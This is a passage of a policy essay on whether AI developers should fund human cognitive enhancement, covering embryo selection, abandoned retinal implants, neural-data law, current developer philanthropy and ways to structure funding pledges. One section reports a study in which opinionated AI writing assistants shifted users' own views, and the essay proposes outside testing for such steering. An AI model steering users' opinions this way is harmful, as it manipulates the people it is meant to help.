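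Awad, Colombatto and colleagues found in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* that over half of their 1,467 American participants supported testing embryos for non-medical traits. This approval doesn't show that the critics are wrong, since elected legislatures in some thirty states passed the old sterilisation laws.

### When the company behind an implant fails

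More than 350 people received the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people limited artificial vision. Its maker, Second Sight, promised that the device would be "ever-improving". Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which summarises an IEEE Spectrum investigation, reports that Second Sight began phasing out the device in 2019 and announced in March 2020 that it was laying off more than 80 of its 108 employees. Patients said they had to learn from others that upgrades had ended. When one man's video processing unit shattered that November, he had to crowdsource a refurbished replacement. Users could leave an ageing device in their eye, where it might interfere with MRI scans, or risk surgery to remove it.

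Patients in other trials have faced similar losses. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which participants had to give up their implants because money ran short, although some would have taken out second mortgages to keep them. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, insurers can refuse to pay for a device's maintenance because it is still experimental. A person who had built a career on an enhanced memory could lose her livelihood if her device were removed or stopped working, and a supplier who knew that could charge her a great deal for repairs.

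Requiring companies to support their implants isn't enough. As Sandberg points out in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, a bankrupt company can't provide that support, and no one can be obliged to do the impossible. He suggests a legal right to repair, with access to technical information and software, and open interfaces that other suppliers can use. He admits that a complex device may still cost patients too much to maintain.

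Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues recommend securing funds for removal or continued support before a study begins, and protecting those funds against bankruptcy. If a trial had 1,000 participants, and each needed $50,000 for removal and $3,000 a year for ten years of support, the reserve would need to be $80 million. A start-up might struggle to raise that much, but a frontier developer could afford it.

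### Brain data and borrowed opinions

People can't choose which signals their neurons produce the way they choose what to type into a chatbot. A headset that reads a request from brain signals might also record tiredness or interest in an advertisement. An AI company that owned the headset could use these recordings to train models or to keep people using its product for longer. Processing the signals on the device and then deleting them would remove much of the danger, though customers would need some way to check that the company did so.

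UNESCO's Recommendation covers brain recordings as well as eye movements, heart rate and other data that companies can use to infer mental states. It also singles out nudging and marketing to people while they sleep as problems for governments to address. National and state laws are often narrower. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but Colorado's rule applies only to data that a company uses or intends to use to identify someone, and California's definition excludes data inferred from non-neural information. A company that guessed its users' moods from their eye movements could therefore fall outside both laws' definitions.

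An AI tool can also influence the thinking it is supposed to support. In Jakesch and colleagues' study *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a later survey.

Someone whose assistant suggests the next phrase may mistake the suggested opinion for their own. Teachers and newspapers also influence people, but their audience can usually see who is speaking and compare several sources. This risk is greatest when the subject is the company that supplies the tool. Outside researchers could test for it by checking whether the tool is as helpful to users arguing against its maker's interests as to those arguing for them.

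### What the law allows

Most countries with a policy on heritable genome editing forbid it. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey, found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. In July 2026, Japan joined the countries with criminal penalties by passing a law that punishes implanting an edited embryo with up to ten years in prison, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). The law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, so it may block the repeated selection that TsviBT favours. Basic research into disease remains legal.

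The American barrier is less direct. Congress adds a clause to its annual spending laws that stops the FDA from considering applications involving edited embryos intended for pregnancy. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* (Bao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a strong practical barrier built piecemeal. The barrier doesn't stop privately funded laboratory research, and some companies hope to change the rules. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the New York start-up Origin Genomics wants to show that the benefits of editing out disease genes outweigh the risks. By contrast, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium in 2025 (Flinn, 2025, *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*).

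A company could also go abroad. The bioethicist Henry Greely told D'Agostino that a facility for a few edits might cost only a couple of million dollars, and that international regulation "with teeth is almost impossible". Preventive, an embryo-editing company that Altman has backed, has explored working in the United Arab Emirates. The company says it aims to prevent serious disease, not to enhance anyone, and won't attempt clinical use until it has established safety.

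Embryo selection faces fewer restrictions. Live Science reports that Britain, Germany and France ban selection by polygenic score, though with loopholes, while American companies sell it openly. UNESCO's Recommendation doesn't cover genetics, and Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that the Recommendation isn't legally binding. Under the Recommendation, adults may use neurotechnology for enhancement, but healthy children should not use it to improve their performance.

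### When funding would be permissible

A developer could reasonably fund enhancement if it met the conditions below that apply to its chosen method:

- **Law.** The work is legal where it takes place, and the developer hasn't moved it abroad to escape a ban.
- **Access.** Any competent provider can license the results on fair terms, and the developer has a funded plan for people who can't afford them.
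- **Refusal.** No employee, pupil or customer loses a job, a school place or an ordinary service by saying no.
- **Children.** Researchers have good evidence of safety, including effects on other traits, before parents use a genetic method. Healthy children don't receive brain devices to raise their performance.
- **Parental choice.** Parents decide which traits to consider, if any, and get no reward for choosing intelligence.
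- **Aftercare.** Money for repair or removal sits in a fund that creditors can't reach, and other suppliers can get the technical information they need.
- **Data and influence.** Brain data stays under the user's control, and independent researchers can test whether the product steers its users' opinions.

A well-designed thinking tool could meet these conditions now. Research on implants could meet them with enough money set aside for participants. Embryo selection for intelligence doesn't yet have the evidence or fair access it needs, although a grant could help provide both. Using edited embryos to start pregnancies doesn't meet the safety condition, and it is illegal in most of the countries surveyed.

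## What do AI developers fund now, and what would meeting an obligation take?

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to run a charitable programme whose main aim is to make healthy people better at thinking. Developers, their foundations and their founders have promised very large sums to charity, but most of the programmes announced so far aim to cure disease, study AI's economic effects or help organisations use AI. The only grant round devoted to human enhancement comes from an outside donor and is far smaller.

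### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded only about $41 million that year, but in March 2026 OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's news brief *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

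That $1 billion is about 0.6 per cent of the foundation's assets. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5 per cent a year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the rule doesn't cover the OpenAI Foundation because it isn't legally a private foundation. However, the foundation would have to sell OpenAI shares to raise that much, and because it began 2025 with $14 million, it needs time to hire people who can spend billions well.

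On its website, the OpenAI Foundation lists three priority programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. The first includes a programme on Alzheimer's disease. A treatment for Alzheimer's would preserve patients' ability to think, but it would be medicine rather than augmentation.

The life sciences programme also supports more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explain that some datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. The same reasoning applies to large sibling studies with proper cognitive tests, which would show how well embryo scores work. The foundation could therefore fund one useful piece of augmentation research without changing its stated reasons for giving.

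The OpenAI Foundation's civil society programme mostly spreads AI use. In October 2026 the foundation announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits exploring how AI might help with community services, the arts and local journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's tools or none.

OpenAI (the company, not the foundation) is paying for 14 independent policy projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. Its investment in Merge Labs is much closer to funding augmentation, but OpenAI hopes to profit from it.

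### Anthropic, Google and Meta

In June 2026 Anthropic promised $150 million for Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 fellows trained to use its chatbot, Claude, with nonprofits for a year. At least 400 host organisations will also receive $10,000 each and free Claude credits. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, reports that the company announced a further $200 million to support workers displaced by AI, starting with research into the disruption. Claude Corps may do a lot of good, but it teaches organisations to use AI, and its design includes no test of whether their staff reason better afterwards. It also introduces many of them to Anthropic's product, whereas OpenAI's community grants avoid promoting OpenAI's products in this way.

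In August 2025, Google promised $1 billion over three years for AI training and tools at American universities, partly as computing services. Its researchers also helped map a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue. Meta gave $2.2 million in early 2025 to a Paris hospital that works with it on decoding typed sentences from brain activity. The university money is mainly for teaching people to use AI, and the brain research is basic science that might one day help patients or, more remotely, contribute to augmentation.

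The companies' products come closer to meeting such an obligation than their charity does. Since 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have added study modes that ask questions and give hints instead of answers. These thinking tools resemble the tutor that avoided most of the harm in the Turkish school trial. But students can switch the study modes off, and the companies have published little evidence about what users of these modes can do without AI.

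### The founders' money

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the seven pledges at $37.8 billion. At the later valuation of $965 billion, the pledges would be worth about $96 billion if the founders still owned the same percentage of the company. Other employees have also committed stock, and Anthropic says it will match their donations.

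Dario Amodei describes this giving as a duty, writing that "wealthy individuals have an obligation" to help with the concentration of wealth that AI may bring (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). AI executives rarely talk about money in terms of obligation. But this obligation concerns inequality and falls on rich people, so it is not a reason to fund augmentation over bed nets.

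Transformer expects much of the money to go to AI safety, politics and global health. Nobody can force the founders to follow through, but two observers it interviewed, including a critic of the effective altruism movement, think they eventually will. One of them, the philosopher Leif Wenar, would be enthusiastic about Anthropic's staff using their wealth to improve their own industry, which they understand better than anyone. Such spending would favour safety research and better-designed chatbots over genetics.

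Other founders have funded work on the brain directly. In 2021, Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropy pledged $500 million over about fifteen years for a Harvard institute that studies natural and artificial intelligence. Elon Musk, whose businesses include an AI developer, had put about $100 million into Neuralink by 2019. Neither is quite a donation to augmentation, because the Harvard gift funds the study of intelligence and the Neuralink money was an investment.

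### Outside donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $2–4 million in its 2026 round on human self-enhancement, out of $20–40 million across all its rounds. The funder is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The organisers said they were funding this work because enhancement, especially of intelligence, gives people another way to keep pace with AI. They invited philosophical work on how to use the technology as well as technical research. Charities and companies could apply.

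The fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November, but no results seem to be public as of 5 December. The final sum could well exceed $4 million, since the fund has exceeded its estimates before. Its main 2024 round reached $19.86 million against an estimate of $5–15 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*), and in 2025 it recommended $34.33 million against an estimate of $10–20 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*).

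Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, so some of the wealth created by frontier AI may already be paying for augmentation research, though that would be one investor's decision rather than any developer's.

A few other donors pay for projects close to thinking tools. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* describes a track for AI projects that help people practise judgement. In one project, AI delegates negotiate how to divide a real fund, to test how deliberation shapes judgement. Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call in September for community projects, including some that would strengthen how people learn and some that would use AI to enhance workers instead of replacing them. The Foresight Institute, which lists neurotechnology among its focus areas, offers researchers grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and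 Berlin (Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*).

### What a thousandth of the spending would buy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's figures from October. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of a $4 million grant round in about three minutes. A thousandth of that sum would be $740 million, more than twice what the BRAIN Initiative, the US government's main brain-research programme, received in 2025.

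The comparison shows that the AI industry could afford to give far more than anyone now does, but capital spending is a bad basis for deciding what developers owe. It is money, often borrowed, that a company spends on buildings and equipment it expects to earn from, not spare income. Some of Amazon's goes on warehouses, and Amazon and Microsoft build data centres partly to rent them to other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the four companies compared, so a levy on this spending would reach them only through the rent they pay.

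The field probably couldn't use $740 million a year well either. TsviBT guesses that developing strong reproductive methods would cost $200 million to $1 billion over five to ten years, or $20 million to $200 million a year. Money beyond that would mostly attract people who had relabelled their existing work. TsviBT, a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, says an ideal application would explain how a specific technology would work, set out a route to building it, and propose a project to remove one of the main obstacles. TsviBT calls this an unrealistic bar, which suggests that few such plans exist.

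A sensible donor would start with inexpensive research to show where larger grants could go. TsviBT wants reviews of what limits brain function, written by people looking for ways to improve it, and analyses of what kind of brain interface could raise intelligence. TsviBT also thinks a project that ignores ethics and the public would deserve to lose support and would probably fail, so some of the early money should go toward addressing both.

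A developer could start on a larger scale with thinking tools, because it already employs the engineers and there is an obvious need for long trials that test people without AI months later. If following one participant for a year cost $2,000, a trial with 5,000 people would cost $10 million, less than a tenth of the Claude Corps budget.

### What became of OpenAI's 20 per cent

AI developers may not deliver the resources they pledge. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to a new alignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". Sources told Fortune that the team never received its share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

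OpenAI had not said publicly whether the team was due a fifth of the chips at once or a smaller amount each year. Nobody outside OpenAI could see how many chips the team received, and the managers who allocated them also needed them for products. The promised chips would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company acquired more. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it has today will be less than 1 per cent of what it has in three years. OpenAI could say that the four years run until July 2027, but with the team gone it would be hard for anyone to check whether it kept the promise.

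The OpenAI Foundation's largest promise has a similar gap. In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, but, as Newsday notes, it didn't say when it would spend the money, so there is no deadline to hold it to.

A pledge to fund augmentation would need to set payments as a share of a figure that grows with the company, give a date for each payment, and name an outside recipient with a contract it could enforce in court.

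### Forms a commitment could take

The simplest way to set a developer's contribution is as a fixed share of revenue. Auditors already check revenue, and it is harder to reduce through accounting than profit. Members of the environmental scheme 1% for the Planet give 1 per cent of sales to approved groups and submit records to prove it, though a member that stops paying loses little more than the right to use the logo. At 0.1 per cent, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would owe $50 million a year, about as much as the field of cognitive augmentation could use well at first.

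The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would bind a developer in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. In their illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profit up to 0.1 per cent of world economic output, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

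Suppose world output is $120 trillion. A developer with a profit of $200 billion would owe 1 per cent of the $80 billion above the first threshold, or $0.8 billion. With a profit of $2.2 trillion, it would owe about $211 billion. A company that is still losing money can sign at no immediate cost, so the clause should be easier to agree on than a yearly payment. But it would pay for very little augmentation until AI had already transformed the economy, too late for smarter people to help with that transformation. O'Keefe and colleagues also meant the money for the common good in general, so augmentation would be only one possible use of it.

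A developer could pledge AI labour instead, meaning a share of the work its models do. This might suit thinking tools, which AI can help to write and test. It suits biology less well, because the main delays in embryo research and gene delivery are in the laboratory. Outsiders would also find the pledge almost impossible to check. A developer could count a million pages of automated literature review as its contribution, and a model's work on a reasoning tool may also improve the developer's own products. Putting the share under a separate board would help, provided the board chose the tasks and could publish the results.

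Donated computing power is easier to measure, since a contract can specify chips and hours. Researchers would then choose what to run. But credits that work only on the donor's system also help the donor gain customers, and a laboratory that needs monkeys or volunteers would still need money for them.

If developers gave through an independent fund, they wouldn't choose the projects. This matters most for research that could embarrass them, such as long-term studies of deskilling. Transformer reports that METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. A laboratory working on gene delivery has less reason to be so strict, because OpenAI gains nothing from a favorable result about neurons. Developers could pay the fund several years' money in advance, so that they couldn't threaten to withdraw it after a bad result.

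Prizes would pay only for success. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, provided the vaccines met a set standard. A developer could similarly promise $100 million for a treatment that raised healthy adults' scores on new, hard problems a year later. Somebody would first have to design a test that people couldn't be coached for. Prizes suit the last stage of research better than the first, because they don't cover a scientist's wages before the discovery.

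| Commitment | Who could enforce it? | Who picks the projects? | Effect on the race with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | The recipient, if there is a contract | The company, unless it gives up the choice | Small |
| Windfall Clause | The recipient, if there is a contract | Whoever runs the receiving trust | None until profits are huge |
| AI labour | Hardly anyone, without access to the company's records | The company, or a separate board | Large if the share is large |
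| Donated computing power | The recipient, if amounts and dates are fixed | Researchers, for work that runs on chips | Large if the share is large |
| Independent fund | The trustees, who already hold whatever is paid in advance | The trustees | Small |
| Prize | The winner, if the money is in escrow | Whoever writes the rules | Small |
| Tax and public research | The state | Public agencies | Similar for every company taxed |

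Of the ways to provide money, an independent fund that receives a contractual share of revenue does best on these tests. It would not replace the developer's own work, because only the developer can change its chatbot and let outsiders study the effects.

### Who goes first

No developer wants to contribute before its rivals do, and this first-mover problem matters most when the contribution is computing power. If a developer's computing power doubles every nine months, giving up 5 per cent of it sets the developer back about three weeks. Giving up 20 per cent sets it back nearly three months, which managers will fight hard to avoid because rivals release new models every few months.

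A conditional pledge could solve much of the problem. For example, five developers could agree that each one that signs will give 5 per cent of its computing power, or the cash equivalent, once four have signed. No developer would fall behind by signing early. An outside auditor would check each contribution, and a developer that underpaid would owe the fund a penalty larger than the amount it saved. A developer that stayed out would still gain three weeks on the others, but it would have to explain its decision to its staff and customers. Competition lawyers would need to review the terms, because an agreement among rivals to limit what they spend on products is more suspect than a joint research grant.

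Developers have paid into a common fund before. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until June 2025, when it announced that the institute was winding down, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund shows that competitors can pay for research together, but it had just over $10 million, including the philanthropists' share, so the amount developers can agree to contribute may be small.

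### The case for leaving it to governments

Bella DeVaan, who studies the charitable giving of the very rich at the Institute for Policy Studies, told Gamboa that AI companies can't be responsible for "their own definition of what their altruistic mandate is", and that the public must determine it. She wants stricter regulation, and wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms.

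One advantage of taxation is that it binds unwilling developers too, so no developer is put at a disadvantage to others in the same country by paying first. Public agencies can also require the scientists they fund to publish data and license patents fairly. Voters can weigh spending on augmentation against spending on schools or hospitals, which seems right for a technology that could change who gets jobs and what children are like. They might well decide against it, since few Americans in Pew's survey welcomed the idea of widespread brain chips.

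But public funding also has limits. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal health funds from paying for research that destroys human embryos, which rules out much of the work on germline methods. The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025, so revenue from a new tax on AI companies might only offset budget cuts. A tax in one country also wouldn't apply to developers in others.

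A developer that wants governments to take over could publicly support the tax and, until it passes, pay into an independent fund. A developer that says governments should fund augmentation but lobbies against the tax is declining to pay. Developers would still have to open their products to independent tests of how AI affects people's thinking, because no public agency can change a company's chatbot or examine its usage records unless the company helps or a law compels it to.
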